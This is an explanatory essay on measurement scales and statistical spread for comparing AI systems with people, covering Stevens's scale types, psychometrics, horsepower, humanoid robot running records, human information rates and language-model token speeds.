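# Units and Spreads for Comparing AI and Human Capability

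## Units, scales and measures of spread

AI researchers, companies and journalists compare AI systems with people in many units, including seconds per task, exam percentiles, IQ points, chess ratings and hours of human work. Each comparison sets a number for the system against what is known about human performance on the same task. Measurement theory, which developed in physics and psychology, is the study of which conclusions each kind of number supports. Most of what a reader needs from it is school arithmetic.

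Suppose human proofreaders check 40 pages an hour on average, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of how far individuals lie from the average) of 10 pages, and their speeds follow a bell curve. An AI system that checks 60 pages an hour is 1.5 times as fast as the average proofreader, two standard deviations above the average, and at about the 98th percentile. An employer who wants to know how much work gets done needs the ratio, which shows that two such systems do the work of three average proofreaders. The gap in standard deviations compares the system's lead with the ordinary differences between proofreaders. The percentile shows how many people are still faster, about 23 in every 1,000.

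These descriptions change by different amounts when the proofreaders' spread or the system's speed changes. If proofreaders differed less, with a standard deviation of 4 pages, the system would still be 1.5 times as fast as the average, but its lead would be five standard deviations, and only one proofreader in 3.5 million would match it instead of one in 44. If the group stayed as it was and the system improved from 80 pages an hour to 160, the ratio would double from 2 to 4 and the gap would grow from 4 standard deviations to 12, but the percentile could rise only from 99.997 towards its limit of 100.

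### The basic statistics

Five people score 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 on a test. Their mean score, the sum of the scores divided by the number of people, is 40. The standard deviation (SD) is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Here the distances are 10, 5, 0, 5 and 10, their squares average 50, and the SD is about 7.1. The coefficient of variation is the SD divided by the mean, here about 18 per cent. It has no unit, so one can use it to compare the spread of people's heights with the spread of their typing speeds. A percentile is the percentage of a stated group that scores below a given result, so the same typing speed may be at the 95th percentile of adults but the 40th percentile of professional typists.

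### Stevens's four scales

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to report on whether human sensation can be measured. After seven years of debate, its 19 members were still divided. One argued that a law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus is meaningless without an explanation of what it means to add two sensations. The committee had debated a loudness scale that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens helped build. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how the numbers can be transformed and still serve their purpose. The table lists his four types, with AI examples from Perrier (2025), *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*. Each type also permits the statistics listed in the rows above it.

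| Scale | Permitted rescaling | Statistics it adds | Everyday example | AI example (Perrier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any relabelling | counts, most common class | numbers on football shirts | type of architecture |
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | median, percentile | hardness of minerals | rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | mean, standard deviation | Celsius, calendar dates | a capability score inferred from test answers |
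| Ratio | multiply by a positive constant | coefficient of variation | length, duration | training time, energy use |

Under the test behind the table, a statement about measurements is meaningful only if it stays true in every re-expression that the scale permits. An afternoon at 20°C is not twice as warm as a morning at 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, and their ratio is 1.36. The ratios differ because each scale's zero is set by convention. Comparisons of differences pass the test, since the rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C on both scales (18 Fahrenheit degrees each time). The Kelvin scale starts from absolute zero, so its ratios are also meaningful. In kelvins the afternoon is 3.5 per cent warmer than the morning, and any other scale with the same zero gives the same figure.

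Measures of spread can also fail the test, though less visibly. A town whose daily temperatures average 10°C with an SD of 5°C has a coefficient of variation of 50 per cent. The same temperatures give 18 per cent in Fahrenheit and under 2 per cent in kelvin. Anyone who reports that people "vary by 15 per cent" in some ability has therefore assumed a true zero for that ability, whether or not they meant to.

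The three descriptions of the proofreading machine need scales of different strength. A percentile needs only a scale that puts results in order. A gap in SDs is (x − m)/s, where x is the machine's result, m the human mean and s the human SD. An interval scale is enough for this, because multiplying every result by a and adding b leaves the gap unchanged, since b drops out of the subtraction and a cancels in the division. The same change turns the ratio x/m into (ax + b)/(am + b), which equals x/m only when b is zero, so this description needs a ratio scale.

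Pages per hour can be ranked and compared by difference or ratio, but essay marks may not support all of these comparisons. Marks of 50, 60 and 70 look evenly spaced, but squaring them gives 2,500, 3,600 and 4,900, which makes the upper gap larger. If the examiners could just as well have used the squared marks, only the ranking of the essays is meaningful.

Stevens did not insist on his own rules. He wrote that most scales psychologists use are ordinal, so strictly speaking nobody should compute means and SDs on them, but that doing so is often useful and the results are wrong only to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal. He placed intelligence among the ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones. His 1959 table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw test scores under "ordinal" and standard scores, with a question mark, under "interval".

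Statisticians have been less happy with the scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that designers of statistical software adopted the four types as a guide while ignoring both the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. This is a fair objection to using the types to forbid calculations, but it applies much less to the rescaling test, which concerns what a finished sentence means. However, one has to apply the test to the thing the sentence is about. The number of exam questions a system answers correctly is a count, so 80 is twice 40, but a system that answers 80 doesn't necessarily have twice the ability of one that answers 40.

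### Normal and lognormal spread

Even on a ratio scale, the mean and SD don't determine how values are distributed far from the middle. A normal distribution, or bell curve, arises when many small influences add up, and each further SD adds the same amount. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, so each further SD of the logarithms multiplies the value by the same factor. Multiplying in this way requires a scale with a true zero, and Stevens allowed logarithms only on ratio scales.

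Suppose that on two tasks the median person produces 40 units an hour and the person at the 84th percentile produces 60. Output is normally distributed on one task, with an SD of 20 units an hour, and lognormally distributed on the other, where an increase of one SD in log output multiplies output by 1.5.

| Steps from the median | Percentile | Normal | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3 | 0 | 18 |
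| −1 | 16 | 20 | 27 |
| 0 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| +1 | 84 | 60 | 60 |
| +2 | 97.7 | 80 | 90 |
| +3 | 99.9 | 100 | 135 |
| +4 | 99.997 | 120 | 203 |

The two curves are so similar near the middle that a study of a few dozen people might well fail to distinguish them. A machine that produces 200 units an hour has five times the median output on both tasks. On the normal task, this is eight SDs above the mean, a level that fewer than one person in a quadrillion would reach, so the machine outperforms everyone. On the lognormal task, about one person in 28,000 does as well, which amounts to thousands of people in a large country. The left tail is some evidence for the lognormal, since three SDs below the median the normal curve gives −20 units an hour, which is impossible. Psychometricians, who build and analyse mental tests, often use the lognormal for speed. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) describes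 the standard response-time model, in which the logarithm of a person's time on a question follows a normal distribution.

### Performance, ability and potential

Ability is latent, so people must infer it from a pattern of successes and failures, whereas a performance, such as a stopwatch reading, is observed directly. Jo and Wilson argue that those who test AI systems habitually report performance as though it were ability. The usual benchmark score, an average over questions, rests on the oldest theory in psychometrics, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error and every question as equally informative. Item response theory (IRT), a family of models that place test-takers and questions on one scale, drops the equal weighting, so two AI systems with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they missed different questions.

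*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies a model of this kind to whole benchmarks. The system's capability C minus the benchmark's difficulty D determines the expected score through an S-shaped curve, which flattens near 0 and 100 per cent. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, so the zero is a convention. "Twice as capable" therefore fails the rescaling test on this scale, as "twice as warm" does in Celsius.

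Ability also differs from potential, but the word "capacity" has blurred the two for ninety years. The American psychologist David Wechsler, who collected data on how far people differ in body and mind, accepted in the second chapter of *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935) that "capacity" had become a synonym for "ability" in psychology. Turkheimer, in *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, thinks this was a mistake with consequences. A car trunk with a capacity of 15 cubic feet can hold that much however many suitcases are in it today, and a test score is like the number of suitcases. If the score is called a capacity, people will read it as a limit on what the person could ever do. Turkheimer is still looking for a good example of a tester who could identify someone with poor results and show that they had the potential to do much better. The same caution applies to AI systems, because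 their results change with the wording of the question and the settings of the model, so a low score may reflect how the testers asked.

### Are mental abilities quantities at all?

The measures discussed so far assume that ability is a quantity. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, the psychologist Joel Michell (2000) argues that no one has shown this. A quantity has additive structure, meaning that its levels are related as sums and multiples of one another. Whether an attribute has this structure is a question of fact; length does, for example, but kinship does not. Michell argues that psychologists built instruments without first addressing this question, and that Stevens's broad definition of measurement, as any assignment of numerals by rule, hid the omission. He calls this a pathology of science, meaning that a whole discipline ignores the fact that its hypothesis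 is untested.

As part of his case, Michell suggests that some people's ability might be neither above, below nor level with that of others. Suppose one person solves questions 1 and 2 and another solves only question 3. Counting correct answers puts the first person ahead, 2 to 1, but neither solved everything the other did and more, so the answers alone do not rank them. Perrier raises the same possibility for AI systems that excel at some tasks and lag at others.

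The British committee had objected that nobody can lay two minds end to end, like rods, to see whether their lengths add. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey proved that measurement doesn't require this. Under their theory, additive conjoint measurement, researchers look for additive structure in how two attributes trade off, using only judgements of "better", "worse" and "equal". Michell gives an example in which performance on a task depends on ability and motivation. Ann has less ability than Ben, and Ben less than Carla, and each works at three levels of motivation.

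1. Ann at level 2 does exactly as well as Ben at level 1. The step in motivation from 1 to 2 therefore makes up for the step in ability from Ann to Ben.
2. Ben at level 3 does exactly as well as Carla at level 2. The step in motivation from 2 to 3 makes up for the step from Ben to Carla.
3. If ability and motivation are quantities that add, equals plus equals give equals. The whole step from 1 to 3 must make up for the whole step from Ann to Carla, so Ann at level 3 should do exactly as well as Carla at level 1.

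The third line is a prediction that can fail. The task might require a method that Ann has never learned, so that no amount of effort gets her to Carla's level. The additive hypothesis would then be wrong for this task. Conjoint measurement is therefore an answer to the claim that psychological measurement is impossible in principle, but not to Michell's own complaint that psychologists have not done the testing. Real answers are also noisy, and the original theory makes no allowance for error. Success is usually taken to justify an interval scale, which would support stating gaps in SDs but not saying "twice as intelligent".

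Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) give another reply in *Why psychometrics is not pathological*. They grant that the criticism applies to the older theory of true scores plus error, but find it largely irrelevant to IRT, whose models use probabilities to deal with error. Michell answered in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* that his charge was against psychometricians, not their models. On the narrow question of scale type, he seems to be right. If we replace each C in the benchmark model above with e^C, and adjust the difficulties and the curve to match, every predicted score stays the same. Yet capabilities of 1, 2 and 3, which were evenly spaced, become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. Good fit to the scores therefore cannot show which spacing is real. The even steps come from the choice of curve, so anyone who relies on them should have a reason for that choice beyond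 good fit.

### Which unit, which people, which conditions

None of this rules out comparing machines with people. It does mean putting some questions to each comparison before drawing anything from it.

Ratios are meaningful for quantities measured in seconds, pages or joules. For an inferred ability, at most differences are meaningful, and only as far as one trusts the model used to infer it. For ranks, neither ratios nor differences are meaningful. Some researchers now claim ratio scales for mental tasks as well, including Hernández-Orallo (2026), who expresses ability in bits in *Artificiality's First Exam*. A formula can give these numbers a true zero, but Michell's question of whether ability itself is proportional to them remains.

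Whether an AI system counts as better or worse than humans depends on which people it is compared with. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that these people are often whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers. They report that experts average about 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. A system that scored 60 per cent would fall below those experts but very probably far above the average adult, so careful writers could call it either subhuman or superhuman on the same evidence.

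People do better with practice, time and a reason to try. For AI systems, the conditions Jo and Wilson list are the phrasing of the question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context. They stress that these shift results systematically, so averaging over more questions does not necessarily cancel their effects. Most benchmarks use a single, hand-chosen wording for each question.

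## Comparing physical strength and speed

Force, power, distance and time all have true zeros, so a claim that a machine is ten times as powerful as a person, or 1.1 times as fast, passes the rescaling test. This makes physical performance the easiest case for comparing people with machines, but the ratio still depends on how long the effort lasts, how heavy the competitors are and how much help they get.

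### Horsepower

In *The Miner's Friend* (1702), the English inventor Thomas Savery described a steam engine that could raise as much water as two horses working together. He counted it as equal to ten or twelve horses, because a mine owner had to keep that many to have two always at work. The number of horses the engine equaled therefore depended on whether the comparison was of power at one moment or work over days.

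Later in the century James Watt, who had improved the steam engine, charged customers a third of the coal they saved by replacing an older engine. This scheme was useless for customers who still used horses, so Watt needed to know how much work a horse does. He reckoned as follows:

1. A horse turned a mill wheel with a radius of 12 feet 144 times an hour, or 2.4 times a minute. It therefore walked 2.4 × 2π × 12, or about 181 feet a minute.
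2. Watt judged that it pulled with a force of 180 pounds.
3. Power is force times speed, which gives about 32,600 foot-pounds a minute.

In 1783 Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton set one horsepower at 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, which is about 746 watts. Other engineers estimated a horse's power differently. John Smeaton's figure was 22,916 foot-pounds a minute, and John Desaguliers's was 44,000, nearly twice as much.

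This disagreement doesn't affect comparisons between engines. Horsepower is now a fixed unit of power, so a 20-horsepower engine has twice the power of a 10-horsepower one. But whether the larger engine can replace 20 horses still depends on how much power a horse produces.

Engineers also used "horsepower" for numbers that did not measure power. Early in the nineteenth century they rated ships' engines in "nominal horsepower", calculated from the size and speed of the piston by assuming a steam pressure of 7 pounds per square inch. The formula understated the power of engines that ran at higher pressures. HMS Dee had a nominal rating of 200 and HMS Penelope one of 600, suggesting that Penelope had three times the power. Calculations from the pressure inside the cylinders gave 272 and 4,703 horsepower, a ratio of 17. Nominal horsepower had a true zero and looked like a ratio scale, but its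 ratios were wrong when the assumed pressure was wrong.

### Power depends on the duration of effort

The table gives typical mechanical power for people and horses. The peak figure for a horse comes from measurements at the 1925 Iowa State Fair, which R. D. Stevenson and R. J. Wassersug cited in *Nature* in 1993. They also found that Watt's estimate of about one horsepower for sustained work agrees with two centuries of farming advice.

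| | Peak, for a few seconds | Sustained, for hours |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | 1.2 hp (890 W) | 0.1 hp (75 W) |
| Trained athlete | 2.5 hp (1,900 W) | 0.35 hp (260 W) |
| Horse | 14.9 hp (11,100 W) | 1 hp (746 W) |

A horse produces about 12 times as much power as a healthy adult at peak and 10 times as much over a working day. Compared with a trained athlete, the ratios are 6 and 3. All four ratios are meaningful, but they suit different purposes. A farmer who wanted to replace a plough horse with labourers would need the working-day ratio for healthy adults, which is 10.

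Whether a person or a machine ranks higher can depend on how long they work. A healthy adult running up a flight of stairs at full effort produces more power than a one-horsepower electric motor, but over an eight-hour shift the motor does ten times as much work as the adult.

### Strength depends on body mass and on the lift

The weight a person can lift is also a ratio quantity, but heavier people have more muscle. The force of a muscle depends roughly on its cross-section, which determines how many fibres pull side by side. If one person is L times as large as another in every dimension, each muscle's cross-section is L² times as large and body mass is L³ times as large. Lifting strength therefore grows roughly as mass to the power 2/3, and strength per kilogram of body mass falls as people get bigger.

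Suppose a 60 kg lifter can raise 120 kg. If strength scales with body weight to the power of 2/3, a 120 kg lifter of the same build should manage 120 × 2^(2/3), or about 190 kg. The heavier lifter is 59 per cent stronger in kilograms lifted but 21 per cent weaker in multiples of body weight (1.6 against 2), and the two are equal after correcting for size with the 2/3 rule. Kilograms lifted are the more useful measure for hiring furniture movers, while the multiple is more useful for climbers, who have to haul up their own bodies. The rule is only an approximation because real lifters differ in build and body fat, but it explains why weightlifting has weight classes.

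The rule also undercuts the popular claim that ants are stronger than people. Suppose a 5-milligram ant can carry ten times its own weight. A 70 kg copy of it would be 241 times as long, and its load in multiples of body weight would be 241 times smaller, so it could carry about 3 kg.

Strength also depends on the movement. Most people can raise more from the floor than above their heads, so a figure in kilograms needs the name of the lift beside it. A forklift truck can raise two tonnes, but only if the load sits on something its forks can get under. A person who holds a 50 kg barbell still overhead exerts a large force but delivers no mechanical power, because nothing moves.

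### Humanoid robots and running records

In 2026, humanoid robots ran faster than the human world records at several distances. On 19 April, a robot called Lightning, built by the Chinese phone maker Honor, completed a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The human record is 57:20, set by the Ugandan runner Jacob Kiplimo in Lisbon six weeks earlier, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026). ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026) gives the record as 56:42, which would reduce the robot's speed advantage from 14 per cent to 12 per cent.

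The robots' progress in a year was much larger than their lead over people. Tiangong Ultra won the first such race, in April 2025, in 2:40:42, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). Lightning was 3.2 times as fast. Smithsonian Magazine's *A humanoid robot just beat the human world record* (2026) reports that only 6 of the 21 robots finished in 2025. Operators had to guide the robots throughout, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026).

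A humanoid robot beat the human sprint records in August 2026, at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. Tiangong Ultra won a 100-metre heat in 9.39 seconds, against Usain Bolt's 9.58. Its time a year earlier was 21.50 seconds, according to The Indian Express' *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026), which cites Reuters. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times then reported 38.15 seconds for 400 metres, in *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026), and 8.64 seconds in the 100-metre final, in *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026). These two times call for a little more caution, because the newspaper's report on the final gives the best time of 2025 as "over 12 seconds", which is hard to reconcile with 21.50.

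| Distance | Robot | Robot's time | Human record | Ratio of speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Tiangong Ultra | 8.64 s | 9.58 s | 1.11 |
| 400 m | Tiangong Ultra | 38.15 s | 43.03 s | 1.13 |
| 21.0975 km | Lightning | 50:26 | 57:20 | 1.14 |

The robots' average speed falls from about 42 km/h over 100 metres to 25 km/h over the half-marathon, and the speeds of the human records fall in nearly the same proportion, from 38 to 22. People slow down because they tire, while for robots a large part of the problem is heat. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, says in Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) that motors could already manage short runs but cooling was the bottleneck over longer ones. Honor cooled the motors by circulating liquid around them.

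### Batteries, helpers and the course

The half-marathon rules allowed the robots a good deal of human help. Each team could have up to three support staff and, with a judge's approval, could change a battery, attend to a fallen robot or switch to a backup robot, according to razomua.media's *Robot Ran Faster Than a Human*. A judge in a golf cart followed each robot and recorded battery swaps and penalty times, according to the Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). Neither the Associated Press nor Scientific American reports whether or how often Lightning's battery was changed. Lightning hit a barricade and fell during the final sprint, and its handlers had to set it upright.

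Battery changes and falls are a poor explanation of the robot's speed, because stops normally add time. They matter much more for claims about endurance. A half-marathon time would not count as an individual record if a human team had sent in a fresh runner halfway.

Steering is harder to account for. Only 38 per cent of the entries ran autonomously, and people piloted the rest remotely. The organisers ranked both kinds together, but multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. Another Lightning, this one remote-controlled, crossed the line first, in 48:19. Its weighted time of 57:59 put it behind three autonomous Honor robots and would put it behind Kiplimo too. So the fastest machine on the course was either 19 per cent faster than the human record or slightly slower than it, depending on whether the factor of 1.2 is applied. That factor reflects the organisers' judgement of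 how much human steering helps, which race times alone can't establish.

The course included slopes, curves and narrow sections, and the Beijing government counted more than ten types of terrain. But the robots ran in their own lane, on a route their teams had rehearsed and mapped. In Scientific American, Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University who trains two-legged robots, compares this "specialized autonomy" to a car that can follow its lane. He would have been more impressed by a robot that could find its way through a crowded market it had never seen. Rodney Brooks, the co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, calls the race a publicity stunt. He argues that a robot that cannot run safely among people has no practical use, however fast it is. That seems right about usefulness, but it doesn't change how fast the robots ran.

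The comparison also depends on which robots and which people are chosen. Lightning was the best of more than 100 entries, and only 47 teams finished, according to Our China Story's *Humanoid robots breaks human marathon record!*. Kiplimo is likewise the best of a very large number of runners, who differ widely. Dallas Express' *Humanoid robot Lightning sets half marathon record faster than any human* reports that the fastest human in Beijing that day took 1:07:47, so Lightning was 34 per cent faster than that runner.

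Which robot is fastest depends on the distance. Lightning won the half-marathon but lost to Tiangong Ultra in the 100-metre heat, although its engineers had lengthened its legs by 10 cm since April. Both robots then crashed into the mat behind the finish, and Lightning left on a stretcher. A sprint time does not measure how well a robot can brake, because timing stops at the finish line.

### Running fast and folding laundry

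Lightning's build suited it to running and little else. Ding points out in Scientific American that the fastest robots have huge motors at the hips and knees, but small arms used mainly for balance. Their shins and feet are light because a heavier foot wastes more energy with each footstrike. He thinks people are wrong to assume that outrunning a human over a half-marathon is harder for a robot than folding laundry.

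One plausible reason is that each stride on a mapped road poses nearly the same problem as the one before, whereas a towel lands in a different shape every time. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, says his company has spent much of the past two years getting its humanoid robot, Digit, to work safely in a warehouse, which is far more orderly than a home.

Brooks explains why spectators misjudge running robots. When a person runs a fast half-marathon, we can infer something about their balance, eyesight and resilience, because these traits tend to occur together in people. The same inference fails for robots because these traits need not occur together in them.

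All this is expert opinion, and Brooks has been making his argument for nearly a decade. Test results would be better evidence. The August games included connecting cables, making beds and sorting medicine among their 51 events, according to Gulf News' *Usain Bolt's 100m world record beaten* (2026). Useful results for tasks like these would include the success rate and any human help as well as the time.

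Handling objects also has ratio units, such as towels folded per hour, but the ratio between a robot and a person can depend heavily on the conditions. Suppose a robot folds 60 towels an hour from a neat stack and 5 an hour from a laundry basket, while a person folds 120 and 100. The robot is half as fast as the person in the first case and a twentieth as fast in the second. Both ratios are correct for their own conditions, but a buyer couldn't use either to predict how the robot would compare with a person on towels tangled in a tumble dryer.

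A ratio unit therefore makes "how many times" meaningful for one quantity under stated conditions, but it cannot rank two competitors overall. If the towel-folding robot could also run 1.14 times as fast as the best human, its ratios would be 1.14 for running and 0.05 for folding. Combining these into one figure for physical ability would require someone to decide how much weight to give each task, which a courier firm and a hotel would do differently.

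## Comparing the speed of thinking and working

"Ten times as fast" means as much for mental work as for running, but people use the word "speed" for four different quantities when they compare minds with machines:

- the rate of elementary operations, such as the firing of a neuron or the tick of a chip's clock
- reaction time, the delay between a signal and the response
- the rate of output, in words or tokens per second (a token is a chunk of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word)
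- the time taken to finish a task.

A machine's advantage on one of these measures is a poor predictor of its advantage on another. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors that tick about 2 billion times a second, a ratio of ten million. Counting all the operations in a brain can reverse the order, because billions of neurons work at once. *Artificial Stupidity* cites another of Bostrom's figures, that the brain performs at most about 10^17 operations a second. A chip that performed 10^15 would be 100 times slower than a brain working at that limit, even with a clock ten million times faster than neurons fire. Neither ratio measures how long a brain or a chip would take to complete a task, such as adding up a column of figures.

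### Reaction time and Hick's law

In 1952 the psychologist W. E. Hick published an experiment in which people watched up to ten lamps and pressed the matching key when one lit up at random. Each key was under a different finger. Their reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. The psychologist Ray Hyman then restated the result in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so identifying one of N equally likely lamps takes log₂ N bits.

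*Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* gives the version of Hick's law that is now commonly used, T = T₀ + b log₂ N. T₀ is the time needed to see the lamp and move the finger, and b is the extra time per bit. Suppose T₀ is 200 milliseconds and b is 150 milliseconds per bit.

| Lamps | Bits | Reaction time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200 ms | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 350 ms | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 500 ms | 4.0 |
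| 8 | 3 | 650 ms | 4.6 |

Each doubling of the number of lamps adds 150 milliseconds to this person's response time. Someone who needs 325 milliseconds with eight lamps is twice as fast as this person at that task, but the ratio may not hold for other numbers of lamps. A circuit that closes the right switch in 1 millisecond, however many lamps there are, is 200 times as fast as the person with one lamp and 650 times as fast with eight.

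As a measure of thinking speed, the slope b has the advantage of excluding delays in the eyes and fingers, but it changes with the task and with practice. *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing* mentions slopes of only 30 to 40 milliseconds per bit, or 25 to 33 bits a second. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites studies in which the number of choices did not affect the reaction times of well-trained people. Their slope was zero, which would imply an infinite rate. Presumably they were responding out of habit instead of choosing deliberately, so the slope reflects how people do the task as well as how fast they think.

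### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, count bits in everyday and competitive activities too, and conclude that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second. Their calculation for an expert typist is as follows:

1. The typist produces 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second.
2. At 5 characters a word, that is 10 keystrokes a second.
3. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the rate is 10 bits a second.

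The task determines which differences count. Pressing another key changes the text, but holding the same key down for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 does not, so it adds no bits. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) calls the quantity that remains "task-relevant information flow". These are some of Zheng and Meister's other estimates:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
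| Playing Tetris at the top level | about 7 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects shown for half a second | 30–50 |

The cube figure comes from a record-level solve. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and the competitor inspected it for about 5.5 seconds, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second.

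The estimates differ by a factor of ten, so "10 bits a second" is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes the same results as a limit of less than 50 bits a second. Some of the higher figures are probably too high. The one for speech, for example, ignores much of the redundancy in language. The difference hardly matters for Zheng and Meister's purposes, because they want to explain why the light-sensitive cones of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second when behaviour uses so few.

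In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei calls Zheng and Meister's finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but says that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates. Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing using the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual systems adapted to a world in which edges spanned about 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180, and learning this takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The example is a reasonable answer about what a brain absorbs from its surroundings, but it doesn't address the continuous muscle adjustments that keep a walker upright. Zheng and Meister leave out dancing because its information rate would be hard to define.

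A more basic problem for comparisons with machines is that bits measure the result of thinking, not the amount of it. Choosing a move in a chess position with 32 legal moves produces at most 5 bits. At that maximum, a player who moves after 3 seconds produces 1.7 bits a second, and one who thinks for 10 minutes produces 0.008. By this measure the first player is 200 times as fast, even if the second examined hundreds more positions.

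### Tokens per second

Language models produce text much faster than people. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives 78.1 tokens a second for the August 2026 version of the Chinese company DeepSeek's largest model. *AI Model Comparison*, an anonymous website, lists about 68 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, though this figure is less reliable. At three-quarters of a word per token, DeepSeek's model writes about 59 words a second, which is 29 times as fast as the expert typist and 22 times as fast as a narrator speaking 160 words a minute.

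Dividing a model's tokens per second by a person's words per second compares the model's drafts and final text with the person's final text alone. Reasoning models generate much of their intermediate work as tokens before they answer, whereas people do most of their thinking silently and may spend an hour on a decision that they then type in five seconds. A ratio of 20 or 30 therefore does not show that the model thinks 20 or 30 times as fast as a person.

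The usual token rate also leaves out waiting time. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* defines output speed as the rate at which tokens arrive after the first chunk. The same company's *GPT-6 Astra (Max)* reports that OpenAI's flagship model, at its maximum setting, takes 208 seconds to produce the first token of its answer, compared with a median of 15 seconds for models at similar prices. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* reports that the wait for the first token grows with the length of the input, even with reasoning switched off.

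Models also need different numbers of tokens for the same task. Suppose one model generates 80 tokens a second and needs 48,000 to fix a bug, while another generates 40 a second and needs 12,000. The first takes ten minutes and the second takes five, even though the second generates tokens more slowly. If a programmer needs an hour, the first model is 6 times as fast and the second is 12 times as fast.

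Token counts alone are a poor guide to speed. GPT-6 Astra (Max) used 54 million tokens on Artificial Analysis' test suite, a quarter fewer than the median of 73 million for comparable models, but it took 19.1 minutes per task, against a median of 12.5. Comparing its time with people's would require timing people on the same tasks and checking that their work was equally good.

### The superhuman coder

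Some forecasts define AI capability by the time taken to finish tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, wrote one for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. They define a "superhuman coder" as an AI system that meets two conditions at a leading AI company:

- With 5 per cent of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has human research engineers.
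- On average, each copy does the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

Under this definition, a system is "30 times as fast" if it completes the tasks in one-thirtieth of the time, even if it doesn't write or "think" at 30 times human speed. A system that wrote code 10 times as fast as the engineer and needed a third as many attempts would qualify, as would one that wrote 30 times as fast and needed the same number of attempts. The definition covers carrying out experiments but not deciding which ones to run, a skill that matters more for forecasts of superhuman AI researchers.

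Using the best engineer as the benchmark makes the target harder to reach. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that AI systems were about 5 times as fast as people on the software tasks that the research organisation METR uses to measure time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete). A critique, *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, points out that METR's human times come from competent people, not from the best engineers in a leading laboratory. If the best engineer were twice as fast as METR's participants, the same systems would be only about 2.5 times as fast as that engineer.

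### Speed, numbers and quality

A company with 200 engineers could run 6,000 superhuman coders. If each worked at 30 times the best engineer's speed, together they would have the nominal capacity of 180,000 engineers as fast as the best one. The type of work determines whether they could do what 180,000 engineers do or what one far better engineer does.

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The superhuman coder is defined by speed and numbers, and its work only needs to be as good as the best engineer's.

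Many copies of a worker can replace one faster worker if the job divides into independent parts. Thirty equally skilled translators can finish a 30-chapter book in the time one of them needs for a chapter, and so can a single translator who works 30 times as fast. If each chapter depends on choices made in the previous one, the thirty have to wait for each other, and only the fast translator still finishes early, by translating the chapters in order. A faster worker can therefore replace many copies more often than the reverse.

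Replacing a better worker with copies is harder. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. If each attempt at a difficult problem has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 300 give 95 per cent. But someone has to recognise the right answer, and copies of one model may well share a blind spot, in which case running more of them adds little.

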